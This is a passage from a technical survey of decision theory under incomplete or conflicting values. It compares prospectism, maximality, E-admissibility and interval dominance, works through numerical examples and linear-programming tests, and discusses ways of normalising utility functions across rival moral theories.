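Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it violates a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an option is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Taking the left box meets this condition, but refusing the dollar in the one-box game does not, because it leaves the agent a dollar worse off whichever prize is inside. They therefore treat the two games differently, even though the chances match.

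They add that the one-box game gives prospectism less support than it seems to. If a die decides which prize goes in the box, with a one-in-six chance of the guitar, the agent should still take the dollar. But if the same die fills the two boxes, prospectism no longer requires the agent to take the right-hand box.

They reply to Hare's argument from reasons with a case in which a charity offers someone a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit as well. The person can't rank the vouchers, but would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. That combination can occur only in the left box. Counting item by item favours the right box, because the chances of each voucher and of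 a suit are the same in both boxes and only the right has a dollar. But the person should clearly take the left. The case is a good objection to counting reasons item by item. It doesn't affect the calculation with utility functions, which assigns values to whole outcomes and also favours the left box here.

Schoenfield's objection is broader. Suppose a donor can't rank a meal programme for the homeless against a school arts programme. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. On the way east, the donor could also give a traveller a lift. Going east has higher expected utility on every function, but the donor is certain that its outcome won't be better than that of going west. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, so it can't require a choice that the agent knows will bring no improvement. She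 suggests that the contrary intuition comes from ordinary cases, where one prize might be better than the other or exactly as good.

The conflict can be sharper than in Hare's case. Doody (2019) argues in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that prospectism sometimes requires choosing an option that is no better than the alternatives and might be worse. The prizes above can illustrate this if we assume three equally likely states.

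| State | Option x | Option y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | guitar | guitar and $1 |
| 2 | camera and $1 | guitar |
| 3 | guitar and $2 | camera |

Option x is a dollar worse than y in state 1, and the agent can't rank their outcomes in either of the other two states. But x dominates y because it has higher expected utility under both utility functions, about 0.677 and 0.343, compared with 0.670 and 0.337 for y.

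### Replies in favour of the bonus

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the bonus. They call the opposing principle Statewise Maximality, although the rule of maximality violates it.

They first deny that an agent may always act on the preferences it would have with full information. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. One bet pays a guitar and a dollar on heads and just a guitar on tails, and another pays just a guitar on heads and a guitar and a dollar on tails. The agent should be indifferent between the bets before it sees the coin, even though it will prefer the one that pays the extra dollar once it does.

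They also argue that treating unranked outcomes as neutral proves too much. If a state in which the agent has no preference counts for neither side, then an option that is better in one state and unranked in the rest should be better overall. That leads to a cycle:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | guitar and $1 | camera | guitar |
| G₂ | guitar | guitar and $1 | camera |
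| G₃ | camera | guitar | guitar and $1 |

G₁ is a dollar better than G₂ in state 1, G₂ is a dollar better than G₃ in state 2, and G₃ is a dollar better than G₁ in state 3. All other comparisons are unranked. Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* makes a similar point about principles that say "not worse" where they should say "at least as good". Maximality avoids the cycle because the three options have the same value vector. Competitiveness doesn't produce the cycle by itself, since it only permits choices, but Francis and Gustafsson think the natural argument for it also supports the stronger principle.

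Schoenfield's claim that only better outcomes matter is harder to answer. They reply that an agent cares about the features that make outcomes better, such as pay and time off, and these can favour an option even when no outcome is better overall. Their example compares a job that pays $160,000 and gives 35 days of holiday with an even chance of two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holiday linearly should prefer the first job, even if they can't rank it against either of the others.

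Their positive argument needs only swaps between outcomes that the agent can rank. Take three equally likely states that pay a guitar, a camera and nothing, in that order. Getting nothing is worse in every respect than getting either prize, so the agent shouldn't mind which of two equally likely states pays the prize and which pays nothing. Swap the guitar with nothing, then the camera with nothing, then the guitar with nothing again. The third state again pays nothing, and the guitar and the camera have changed places. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between the first arrangement and the last. The sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore the third state, which pays nothing in both arrangements. So it doesn't matter which box holds which prize, and adding a dollar to the right-hand box makes that box better.

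The axioms behind a value set make it hard to reject the sure-thing principle, or to deny that transitivity holds when preferences have gaps. These axioms apply to lotteries, and the left box is an even chance of a guitar or a camera. By independence, adding a dollar to the guitar improves the lottery, and adding a dollar to the camera improves it again. A theory that permits the left box must either give up independence or let permission depend on which prizes occur in the same state. Schoenfield accepts that this calls for a new kind of decision theory.

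## E-admissibility and the dispute over convex value sets

For a menu A and a value set U, E-admissibility permits every option that at least one function ranks first or joint first:

E(A) = {x in A : some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A}.

The E in E-admissibility stands for expectation. An option x is maximal if, for each rival, some function in the set gives x at least as high a value as that rival, and the function can differ from rival to rival. An option is E-admissible if a single function gives it at least as high a value as every rival. Maximality therefore permits everything that E-admissibility permits, and sometimes more.

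Levi treats each function in the set as an evaluation the agent hasn't ruled out. He holds that nobody should choose an option that is best on none of these evaluations, just as nobody should believe a proposition they have ruled out.

### The six options, with and without averages

Suppose first that U contains only u₁ and u₂. Option f scores highest under u₁ and g scores highest under u₂, so E-admissibility permits only f and g. It rejects c because c comes second under u₂ and fourth under u₁.

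Now add every weighted average wu₁ + (1−w)u₂, with w between 0 and 1.

| Option | Expected utility at weight w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | w | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| g | 1 − w | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h | 0.2 + 0.55w | 0.365 | 0.475 | 0.64 |
| d | 0.1 + 0.6w | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| e | 0.3 + 0.2w | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

Option g is best up to w = 0.4, c from 0.4 to 0.6, and f from 0.6 upwards. The permitted set is now f, g and c.

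Option h is not E-admissible in either case. With two functions, f beats it under u₁ and g beats it under u₂. With the averages added, h would have to do at least as well as both f and c at the same weight w. It does so against f only if 0.2 + 0.55w ≥ w, which means w is at most about 0.44, and against c only if 0.2 + 0.55w ≥ 0.6, which means w is at least about 0.73. Removing c would not make h E-admissible, because h does at least as well as g only when w is at least about 0.52. Option h is still maximal because each comparison can use a different weight, a low one against f and a high one against c.

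### A mixture beats what no function ranks first

The main argument for E-admissibility is that the agent could do better than h by choosing at random. Suppose it takes f with probability 0.55 and c with probability 0.45. This mixture has the value vector (0.82, 0.27), so its value is 0.07 higher than h's under both functions, and therefore under every average of them.

A theorem David Pearce proved in a 1984 paper on game theory shows that such a mixture always exists. Seidenfeld and colleagues state it for a finite menu and finitely many states of the world. If an act doesn't maximise expected utility under any probability distribution over the states, then some mixture of the acts on the menu gives more utility than that act in every state. To apply this to values, we replace the states with utility functions and the probabilities with weights. If x isn't best under any weighted average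 of u₁, …, uₙ, then some mixture has higher expected utility than x under every one of those functions.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a mixture to maximize its lead over x, and the other picks the weights to minimize that lead. Since x is never best, the first player can get a positive lead if they see the weights before choosing. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can secure the same lead without seeing the weights, so a single mixture beats x whatever the weights are. For h, the second player's best choice is w = 0.6, where f and c both score 0.6 and h scores 0.53. The difference of 0.07 equals the lead that the mixture above guarantees.

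Schervish and colleagues illustrate the difference between the rules with three bets on two states. The bets have values (1, 0) for f, (0, 1) for g and (0.4, 0.4) for a third option, and the value set contains the averages that put weight w on the first coordinate, with w from 0.25 to 0.75. The third option is worth 0.4 throughout, while f and g each range from 0.25 to 0.75. Option f beats the third whenever w is above 0.4, and g beats it whenever w is below 0.6. E-admissibility therefore rejects the third option, because at least one of the others beats it under every function in the set. Maximality permits all three, because no single option beats another under every function. A fair coin toss between f and g is worth 0.5 under every function in the set.

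Levi's own example shows that E-admissibility responds to the size of gains and losses. One option is worth 55 under u₁ and −45 under u₂, another is worth −45 and 55, and a third is worth 0 under both. If U contains all the averages, E-admissibility rejects the third option, because the other two are worth 5 each at equal weights. If every score of the first two options is lowered by 10, they are worth −5 each at equal weights, so E-admissibility permits the third option. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, and Levi objects that it ignores relevant information.

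Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, describes this as the difference between a second-worst and a second-best option. In his example, two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on whether to stay in Iraq, leave at once or withdraw in phases. Each man's favourite is the other's least favourite, and both rank phased withdrawal in the middle. If each leader's best option scores 1 and his worst scores 0, phased withdrawal is second worst when it scores below 0.5 for both. Given convexity, E-admissibility keeps the middle option exactly when its two scores add up to at least 1. Levi says instead that it rejects the middle option exactly when that option is second worst, which isn't quite right. On a menu of f, g and h, h scores 0.75 and 0.2, so it isn't second worst in his sense, but no weighted average of the two utility functions ranks it first.

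### When the two rules agree

If all mixtures are on the menu, maximality rejects h too. Walley proved that the two rules then permit the same options if the set of probabilities (here, utility functions) is convex and closed. Schervish and colleagues prove this again and extend it to open convex sets when the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures. They also show that the mixture that beats a rejected option can consist entirely of E-admissible options, as the mixture of f and c does. Evren's theorem, covered earlier, gives the same equivalence for incomplete preferences.

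Adding mixtures doesn't affect which of the original options E-admissibility permits. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it can't exceed the best of them.

The agreement depends on convexity. Suppose U contains only u₁ and u₂, and the menu contains every mixture. No mixture beats c under both functions, since c is best when u₁ and u₂ are weighted equally. Maximality therefore permits c, but E-admissibility rejects it.

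The set must also contain enough of its boundary, as another example from Schervish and colleagues shows. In terms of values, it has three basic utility functions and three options:

- x, at (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2)
- y, at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2)
- z, at (1, 0, 0)

With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the functions, x is worth 0.2 − 2w₁ + w₂, y is worth 0.2 and z is worth w₁. In the value set, w₁ goes up to a third, and w₂ is less than 2w₁ when w₁ is 0.2 or below and at most 2w₁ when w₁ is higher. The set is convex, but part of one edge is missing.

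Option x matches y only on the remaining part of that edge, where w₂ = 2w₁ and w₁ is above 0.2. Both are worth 0.2 there, but z is worth more, so x is never best. Still, no mixture of y and z beats x everywhere. Option y alone ties with x on the remaining part of the edge. Any mixture that includes some of z is worth less than 0.2 when w₁ is below 0.2, while the value of x gets arbitrarily close to 0.2 near the missing part of the edge. So maximality permits x even when every mixture is on the menu, but E-admissibility rejects it.

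Adding the function with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) changes which options are E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. The same options are maximal with or without that function. This difference can't arise if the value set is convex and compact.

### Does a mixture count if the agent can't choose it?

Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, asks why an option's failure in a larger menu should matter when the agent is choosing from a smaller one. If the agent can toss a suitable coin, the mixture is on the menu, and maximality also rejects h. If it can't, as when a hospital network is not allowed to pick its organ-sharing policy by lottery, no single option it can choose beats h. Either way, the mixture argument gives no reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

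Levi can't rely on mixtures being available, because he thinks most menus don't contain all of them. If every menu did, he points out, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. His case for E-admissibility therefore rests on the comparison with belief. Whatever weights the agent gives u₁ and u₂, some option is better than h. Sen would answer that the agent still can't say which option that is, since it is f on some weights and c or g on others. They disagree about whether an agent should reject an option when each way of resolving its conflict ranks some alternative higher, or only when they all rank the same alternative higher.

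Another objection is that a mixture of f and c, decided by a coin toss, always yields one of the two, and the agent prefers neither to h. It is hard to see how the agent could prefer the toss. As with Hare's two boxes, though, denying that the toss is better means giving up independence as well as E-admissibility.

A mixture of permitted options can also be worse than another available option. E-admissibility permits both f and g, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5 under each utility function, while c is worth 0.6. An agent may therefore choose f or g outright, but should not toss a coin between them when c is available. Bradley shows that the same is true of maximality.

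### Should a value set contain every average?

If U contains only u₁ and u₂, E-admissibility can reject a compromise that is nearly optimal under both. Even if c scored (0.99, 0.99) instead of (0.6, 0.6), the rule would reject it, because f scores 1 under u₁ and g scores 1 under u₂. The mixture argument can't justify this rejection, because every mixture of f and g is far worse than c under at least one of the two functions.

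Levi avoids the problem by requiring value sets to be convex. In a 2005 talk, which Seidenfeld's retrospective *Isaac Levi* (2019) reproduces in part, Levi argues that an agent shouldn't rule out any potential resolution of a conflict in its values, and a weighted average is one such resolution. He also argues from the preferences that two utility functions share. Every average of the two functions keeps all of these preferences, and apart from changes of scale, no other function keeps them all over a menu and its mixtures. So Levi thinks that two people who suspend judgment on what divides them should treat every average as permissible.

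Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept E-admissibility but don't require convexity. They show that an agent's choices can reveal whether a particular average belongs to its set. To test for equal weights, one can offer the agent f, g and a third option at (0.5, 0.5). All three tie under the equal-weight average, but f or g is better than the third option under any other average. The agent may therefore choose the third option only if the equal-weight average is in its set. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a similar menu for every probability distribution, so no two sets of probabilities lead to the same choices on every menu. Levi replies that being able to tell the sets apart doesn't show that a rational agent may have a non-convex one.

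A stronger case for non-convex sets comes from judgments that compare more than two options. Imagine an official who would never choose c when f and g are both available, but can't say which of them is better than c. Decadt and colleagues have a method for turning such statements into sets of probabilities. Applied to values, it requires every function in the set to rank f or g above c. Since f is better than c only when w is above 0.6, and g only when w is below 0.4, the official's value set has a gap from 0.4 to 0.6. A convex set would have to lie entirely on one side of the gap, so the official would definitely prefer f to c or definitely prefer g to c. Levi could reply that someone who dislikes compromises this much has left a drawback out of c's scores. That may be true of some officials, but it isn't obvious that it must be true of all of them.

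Other objections to convexity concern beliefs. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives an example from Richard Jeffrey, in which two events are independent and each has a probability of 1/3 on one distribution and 2/3 on another. On the average of the two distributions, each event has a probability of 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18 instead of 1/4, so they are no longer independent. Seidenfeld and colleagues want an agent to be able to treat two events as independent under every probability function in its set. Otherwise, information about one event could be valuable for a decision that depends only on the other. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) finds that judging events independent in this way has strong consequences, which might support E-admissibility.

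The earlier example of the two advisers, who differ in both beliefs and values, is harder for Levi. He concedes that the set of expected utility functions can't be convex in such cases. Instead, he requires that the set of probabilities and the set of utilities each be convex, and he combines every probability function with every utility function. His reason is that beliefs should depend on evidence, so a conflict about values shouldn't change which probabilities are permissible.

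But the combinations can overturn a preference that both advisers share. The dry bet is better under the first adviser's beliefs and the second's values, so Levi's theory permits it even though both advisers prefer the rain bet. That fits badly with his appeal elsewhere to shared preferences. Letting utilities vary with the state of the world doesn't solve the problem. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that a compromise between two agents can respect what they agree on only under very restrictive conditions.

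The objections about beliefs do not apply when the probabilities are known and only the values conflict. Levi notes that his critics accept that a set of utilities for outcomes can be convex but deny that it must be. Both sides say they want rationality to demand as little as possible. Levi takes this to mean that agents should rule out fewer utility functions, while his critics take it to mean that the theory should rule out fewer kinds of set. For values alone, including the averages is a sensible default, because without them E-admissibility can reject an option as good as (0.99, 0.99). But the official's judgment is coherent, and a strict convexity requirement would leave no way to represent it.

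### Security as a second stage

Levi's usual example of a secondary criterion for choosing among permitted options is security, which here means an option's lowest expected utility across the value set. If U contains all the averages, the lowest scores of f, g and c are 0, 0 and 0.6, so security selects c. But if U contains only u₁ and u₂, c is not E-admissible, so it can't be chosen despite its higher security.

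Levi contrasts this with the proposal of Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who choose the option with the highest minimum from the whole menu. In the example with scores of 55 and −45, they choose the option worth 0, which Levi forbids because it isn't best on any average. Walley lets the agent apply security after maximality. This gives the same result as applying it to the whole menu, because an option with the highest minimum is never dominated.

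The second stage can make a choice depend on an option that the agent doesn't take. Bradley's example uses payoffs that depend on a coin of unknown bias, but it works equally well with two utility functions and all their averages. On a menu of (10, 0) and (3, 3), both options are E-admissible and security selects (3, 3). If (−1, 8) is added, (3, 3) is no longer E-admissible, because it is at least as good as (10, 0) only when w is at most 0.3, and at least as good as (−1, 8) only when w is at least about 0.56. The agent then switches to (10, 0), which has a higher minimum than (−1, 8).

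Levi accepts such switches, because he sees no reason why choices based on security should follow a single ranking.

Another problem with applying security to values is that it compares scores from different utility functions. Adding 5 to every u₂ score doesn't affect E-admissibility, but it changes (10, 0) to (10, 5) and (3, 3) to (3, 8). In a choice between these two options, security then selects the first instead of the second.

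### Testing an option by linear programming

When U consists of all weighted averages of u₁, …, uₘ, it contains infinitely many functions, so we can't check them one by one. But we can search for suitable weights with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, give a test of this kind for sets of probabilities. For values, the test for an option x has these steps:

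1. Assign an unknown weight, zero or more, to each utility function.
2. For every other option y on the menu, require the weighted sum of x's scores to be at least as large as that of y's.
3. Let z be the total of the weights, and require it to be at most 1.
4. Maximise z.

If the maximum is 1, the weights define an average under which x is best, so x is E-admissible. If it is 0, no such average exists. Testing all n options on a menu takes n of these programs, and limits on the weights can be added as constraints.

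For h to do at least as well as f, the weight on u₂ must be at least 1.25 times the weight on u₁. For h to do at least as well as c, the weight on u₁ must be at least about 2.67 times the weight on u₂. Only zero weights satisfy both, so the maximum total weight is 0 and h fails. For c, weights of 0.5 each satisfy every constraint and add up to 1.

As an alternative test, Decadt and colleagues use the dual, a second linear program derived from the first. The dual has a solution exactly when the option is not E-admissible. If U contains all the averages, we can rescale that solution into the probabilities of a mixture that beats the option. For h, one solution is the mixture of 55 per cent f and 45 per cent c.

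Utkin and Augustin extend the test to mixtures. A mixture is E-admissible only if all the options in it are best under the same function, so their method tests groups of options together. Options f and c tie for best at w = 0.6, so every mixture of the two is E-admissible. Options f and g tie at w = 0.5, but c is better there, so no mixture that includes both f and g is E-admissible. If a group fails, every larger group that contains it also fails and doesn't need to be tested.

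Non-convex sets take more computation. The official's statement about c leaves two possibilities, that f is better than c or that g is, and Decadt and colleagues would run a separate program for each. An option is E-admissible if at least one of the programs has a solution. Each further statement multiplies the number of cases, so ten statements with two possibilities each could require 1,024 programs for a single option.

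## Interval dominance and the need for a common scale

Interval dominance uses only two numbers for each option: its lowest and highest expected utility across the value set, written low(x) and high(x). For a menu A, the permitted set is

I(A) = {x in A : high(x) ≥ low(y) for every y in A}.

To apply the rule, we find the greatest low on the menu and reject every option whose high is below it. In the running example the greatest low belongs to c, which is worth 0.6 under both functions. Option e is worth at most 0.5, so the rule rejects it. Every other option has a high of at least 0.6, so the rule permits f, g, c, h and d. Adding weighted averages to the value set doesn't change any option's high or low, because an average lies between the values it combines.

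The rule keeps d even though h dominates it. Option d is worth between 0.1 and 0.7 and h between 0.2 and 0.75, so the intervals overlap. Both functions give h a higher value than d, but the intervals don't show which function gives which value.

The same thing happens in Troffaes's coin example, where the chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected payoff lies between 0.932 and 2.78. Another bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected payoff exceeds the first bet's by at least 0.02 whatever the chance of heads, so maximality rejects the first bet. Interval dominance keeps it because its highest expected payoff, 2.78, is above the lowest expected payoff of every available option.

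### A cheap first screen

Interval dominance may reject too little, but it never rejects an option that maximality would keep. If low(y) is greater than high(x), then for every function u,

u(y) ≥ low(y) > high(x) ≥ u(x),

so y dominates x. Maximality and E-admissibility would both reject x as well.

Troffaes therefore suggests applying interval dominance first, then one of the stricter rules. For a menu of n options, interval dominance requires only 2n bounds, while maximality requires up to n² − n comparisons. With 256 options, that is 512 bounds or up to 65,280 comparisons. The difference matters most when constraints define the set of probabilities or utilities, since each bound and each comparison may then require its own linear program.

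The saving is smaller in practice. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, generated random decision problems with 16, 64 or 256 options and timed several ways of finding the maximal ones. Screening with interval dominance sped up methods that solve one large linear program per option, but slowed down the two fastest methods, which solve many small programs.

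The fastest method first sorts the options by their expected utility under one probability function in the set. Only options higher in this order can dominate a given option, which halves the maximum number of comparisons. The method can also stop a comparison as soon as the sign of the answer is clear. The screen computes the same number of bounds however easy the menu is. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021), a later paper by the same team, introduced stopping rules for the screen too. These helped unless the constraints on the probabilities far outnumbered the options and outcomes.

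Sometimes an analyst has only an interval for each strategy's expected utility. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) considers models where this happens because nobody knows exactly how the uncertain inputs depend on one another. It lists interval dominance and maximality among the rules an analyst could then use. In health economics, its main application, the usual measure is net monetary benefit, so the bounds for every strategy are in the same currency.

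A shared currency also gives the rule a natural interpretation in terms of prices. According to *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022), when interval dominance rules out an option, there is some price at which the agent would sell that option and buy another one on the menu. No such price exists if the options' values come from utility functions with unrelated units.

### Changing the units

Suppose we multiply u₂ by 10. This doesn't change any preference that u₂ represents, but it does change the intervals.

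| Option | Original interval | Interval with u₂ multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| g | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 to 6 |
| h | 0.2 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 2 |
| d | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| e | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 |

The greatest low is now h's 0.75, and every option's high is at least 1, so the rule permits all six options. That includes e, although c is still better than e under both functions.

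Moving the zero has the same effect. If we keep the same units and add 1 to every u₂ score, f is worth 1 under both functions, and its low of 1 is the greatest. No option has a high below 1, so the rule again permits everything.

Such changes don't affect maximality, as shown earlier. They also don't affect E-admissibility when the value set is a finite list, since each function still ranks the same option first.

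It is less obvious that E-admissibility is immune when the value set contains all the weighted averages, because rescaling a function changes what each average means. Let vᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with every aᵢ positive. An average of the new functions is

w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ = w₁a₁u₁ + … + wₘaₘuₘ + a constant.

Let S be the sum of the coefficients wᵢaᵢ. Dividing by S turns them into weights that add up to 1, so the new average ranks options the same way as an old average with weights wᵢaᵢ/S. The reverse also holds, so every old average has a matching new one. The two sets of averages therefore give the same rankings, and E-admissibility permits the same options. In the running example, c was best when the weight on u₁ was between 0.4 and 0.6. After the change, it is best when that weight is between about 0.87 and 0.94.

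This argument fails if the weights can't take every value. Suppose a designer accepts only averages that put between 0.45 and 0.55 of the weight on u₁. Option c is then best at every accepted weight, so E-admissibility permits only c. If someone multiplies u₂ by 10 and keeps the same limits on the weights, g is best at every accepted weight (at equal weights it scores 5, against 3.3 for c), so E-admissibility permits only g. Maximality also permits only c before the rescaling and only g after it.

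The mistake is to leave the limits unchanged, because a weight is an exchange rate between two units. When the units change, the limits should become about 0.89 and 0.92. A designer who restricts the weights has therefore decided how the units compare. But E-admissibility doesn't require a common zero, since adding a constant to u₂ changes every option's average by the same amount. Interval dominance requires both a common unit and a common zero.

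### Equal ranges

The simplest way to fix both is to give every utility function the same highest and lowest value:

v(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

The worst and best options, which may differ from one function to another, get 0 and 1. The running example already uses this scale.

In economics, Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, combine different people's preferences by normalising each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then summing them. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice when the options include lotteries. The method violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. This is because comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires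 information about how each person ranks other options as well.

In *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) normalise the utility functions in a set to a common scale before computing intervals. They do this because halving every value of a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so an interval that mixed values from the original and halved functions would be meaningless. They do not normalise the functions for their versions of maximality and E-admissibility.

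Jansen and colleagues add a parameter δ, the smallest difference in utility the person can notice, and exclude utility functions that represent a stated preference by a difference smaller than δ. Raising δ narrows the intervals. In one of their examples, the first act is worth at least 0.5 and the second can come arbitrarily close to 0.5, so interval dominance could not separate them. With δ at 0.1, the second act is worth at most 0.45 and the rule would reject it. The result depends on δ as well as on the scale, and they admit that δ is hard to measure when preferences are incomplete.

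The main objection to equal ranges comes from work on moral uncertainty, where the utility functions represent rival moral theories and the agent gives each theory a probability. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord look for a scale that gives theories equal influence. They suggest, more speculatively, that it could also help a government weigh goods that have no common measure, such as welfare and the environment.

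In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. The second theory sorts nearly all actions into permissible and forbidden, so the difference between telling the truth and lying spans its whole range. When the method gives both theories equal ranges, a single lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory is far below 1 per cent. The method ignores how the other options are spread between the two extremes.

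### Equal variances

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a function's values spread around their mean. With mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), the normalised function is

v(x) = (u(x) − μ) / σ.

They give two arguments for this. In the first, a utility function is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options. A function that is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function of that kind. With straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But the result depends on how distance is defined. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal influence means equal ranges.

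Their second argument borrows from the study of voting power. They ask how much a theory gains, by its own standards, when the agent becomes slightly more confident in it. Under some assumptions about which decisions and rival theories the agent might face, equalising the variance is the only method that makes this gain the same for every theory. If they count only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, not how much the change matters, they need to equalise a different measure of spread.

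They also rule out two other proposals, which equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum, or from the minimum to the mean, across functions. Suppose one function gives nine options a value of 1 and a tenth option 0, and another reverses these values. The two are mirror images, so neither should count for more. But the distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.1 for the first function and 0.9 for the second, so equalising it gives the first nine times the influence of the second. Equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean gives the second nine times the influence of the first.

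They favour variance only tentatively. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with the same three researchers, reports that the search for a principled method failed in a sense, because no normalisation was clearly best.

In the running example, equal variances lead to the same choice as equal ranges. Option e now scores at most −0.20 and c at least 0.03, so interval dominance rejects only e. But variance depends on how many options of each kind we count. If we add three exact copies of g to the list, e's highest score rises to 0.28, while c's lowest is only 0.05. Interval dominance then permits e, even though the copies give us nothing new to choose.

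One could avoid this by weighting the options so that copies share a single weight, but someone has to decide what counts as a copy. MacAskill and colleagues weight each option by the probability the agent gives to facing it before it has learned anything. They concede that an agent will often have little idea where an option falls in such a distribution. The formula also sets each function's mean to zero, which is harmless for their purpose because they only add functions up. For interval dominance, though, this is a real assumption that an average option on one function is worth as much as an average option on another.

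### Reference outcomes

A third method picks two outcomes, one good and one bad, and makes every function agree about them:

v(x) = (u(x) − u(bad)) / (u(good) − u(bad)).

Every function must rank the good reference outcome above the bad one. *Fair Utilitarianism* treats equal ranges as the most common case, where the best option is the good reference and the worst is the bad one. But the references can be any outcomes that people understand well.

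Engineers use a version of this to combine performance measures. *BACQ* (2024), a project to benchmark quantum computers, chooses one level of each measure that is entirely unsatisfactory and one that is good enough. It gives all the unsatisfactory levels one utility and all the good-enough levels another. Fixed references have an advantage over the other two methods because neither an extreme option nor a set of copies affects the scale.

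The references are difficult to choose because either choice below favours one theory. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which divides the total by the number of people. If the two theories agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under total utilitarianism, so it determines almost every decision. If they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision.

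The choice of reference can determine whether interval dominance rejects an obviously bad option. In the earlier career example, unemployment is worth 0, career a is worth 1 and career b is worth between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the agent can have career b for certain, or a 40 per cent chance of career b and otherwise unemployment. The gamble is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, which overlaps with the interval for b, so interval dominance permits it. If we instead fix career b at 1 and let the value of a vary, the gamble is worth exactly 0.4 and interval dominance rejects it. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, and every utility function ranks the certain job above the gamble.

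### A scale that depends on the menu

An agent may not know every option it could ever face, so it is tempting to take the best and worst options from the current menu. The running example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a new option z, at (0.1, 10), joins the other six. On the original scale, c still has the greatest low, so interval dominance still rejects e. But z has raised the top of the second function's range from 1 to 10. To make u₂ run from 0 to 1 again, we have to divide all its scores by 10:

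| Option | u₁ | u₂ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| h | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| z | 0.1 | 1 |

Option z now has the greatest low, at only 0.1. Option e reaches 0.5, so the rule permits it. The agent would reject e from the original menu but could choose it once z is available, although adding z gives the agent no reason to think better of e.

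Removing options can have the opposite effect. On a menu of just h and d, both functions rank h above d, so rescaling gives h a score of 1 and d a score of 0, and interval dominance rejects d. It permits d when all six options are present. On any two-option menu, interval dominance with this scale permits the same options as maximality, and it becomes more lenient only when other options widen the ranges.

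Scaling within the menu can produce a cycle for an agent that averages its utility functions. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three moral theories and three options.

| Option | Theory R (probability 0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, each theory assigns 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the agent chooses the option ranked higher by theories with more than half the total probability. It chooses B over A (0.7 to 0.3), C over B (0.7 to 0.3) and A over C (0.6 to 0.4), which is a cycle. If the original numbers are kept fixed for every menu, the averages are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and the cycle disappears.

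They also object that scaling within the menu makes every decision equally important under every theory, which they consider a more serious problem than the cycles. Whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian, but the method ignores this difference.

A scale fixed in advance avoids all of this. It still violates Arrow's independence condition, because comparisons depend on the outcomes that set the scale. But those outcomes stay the same from one decision to the next, so adding z to the menu can't bring back e.

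### If there is no common scale

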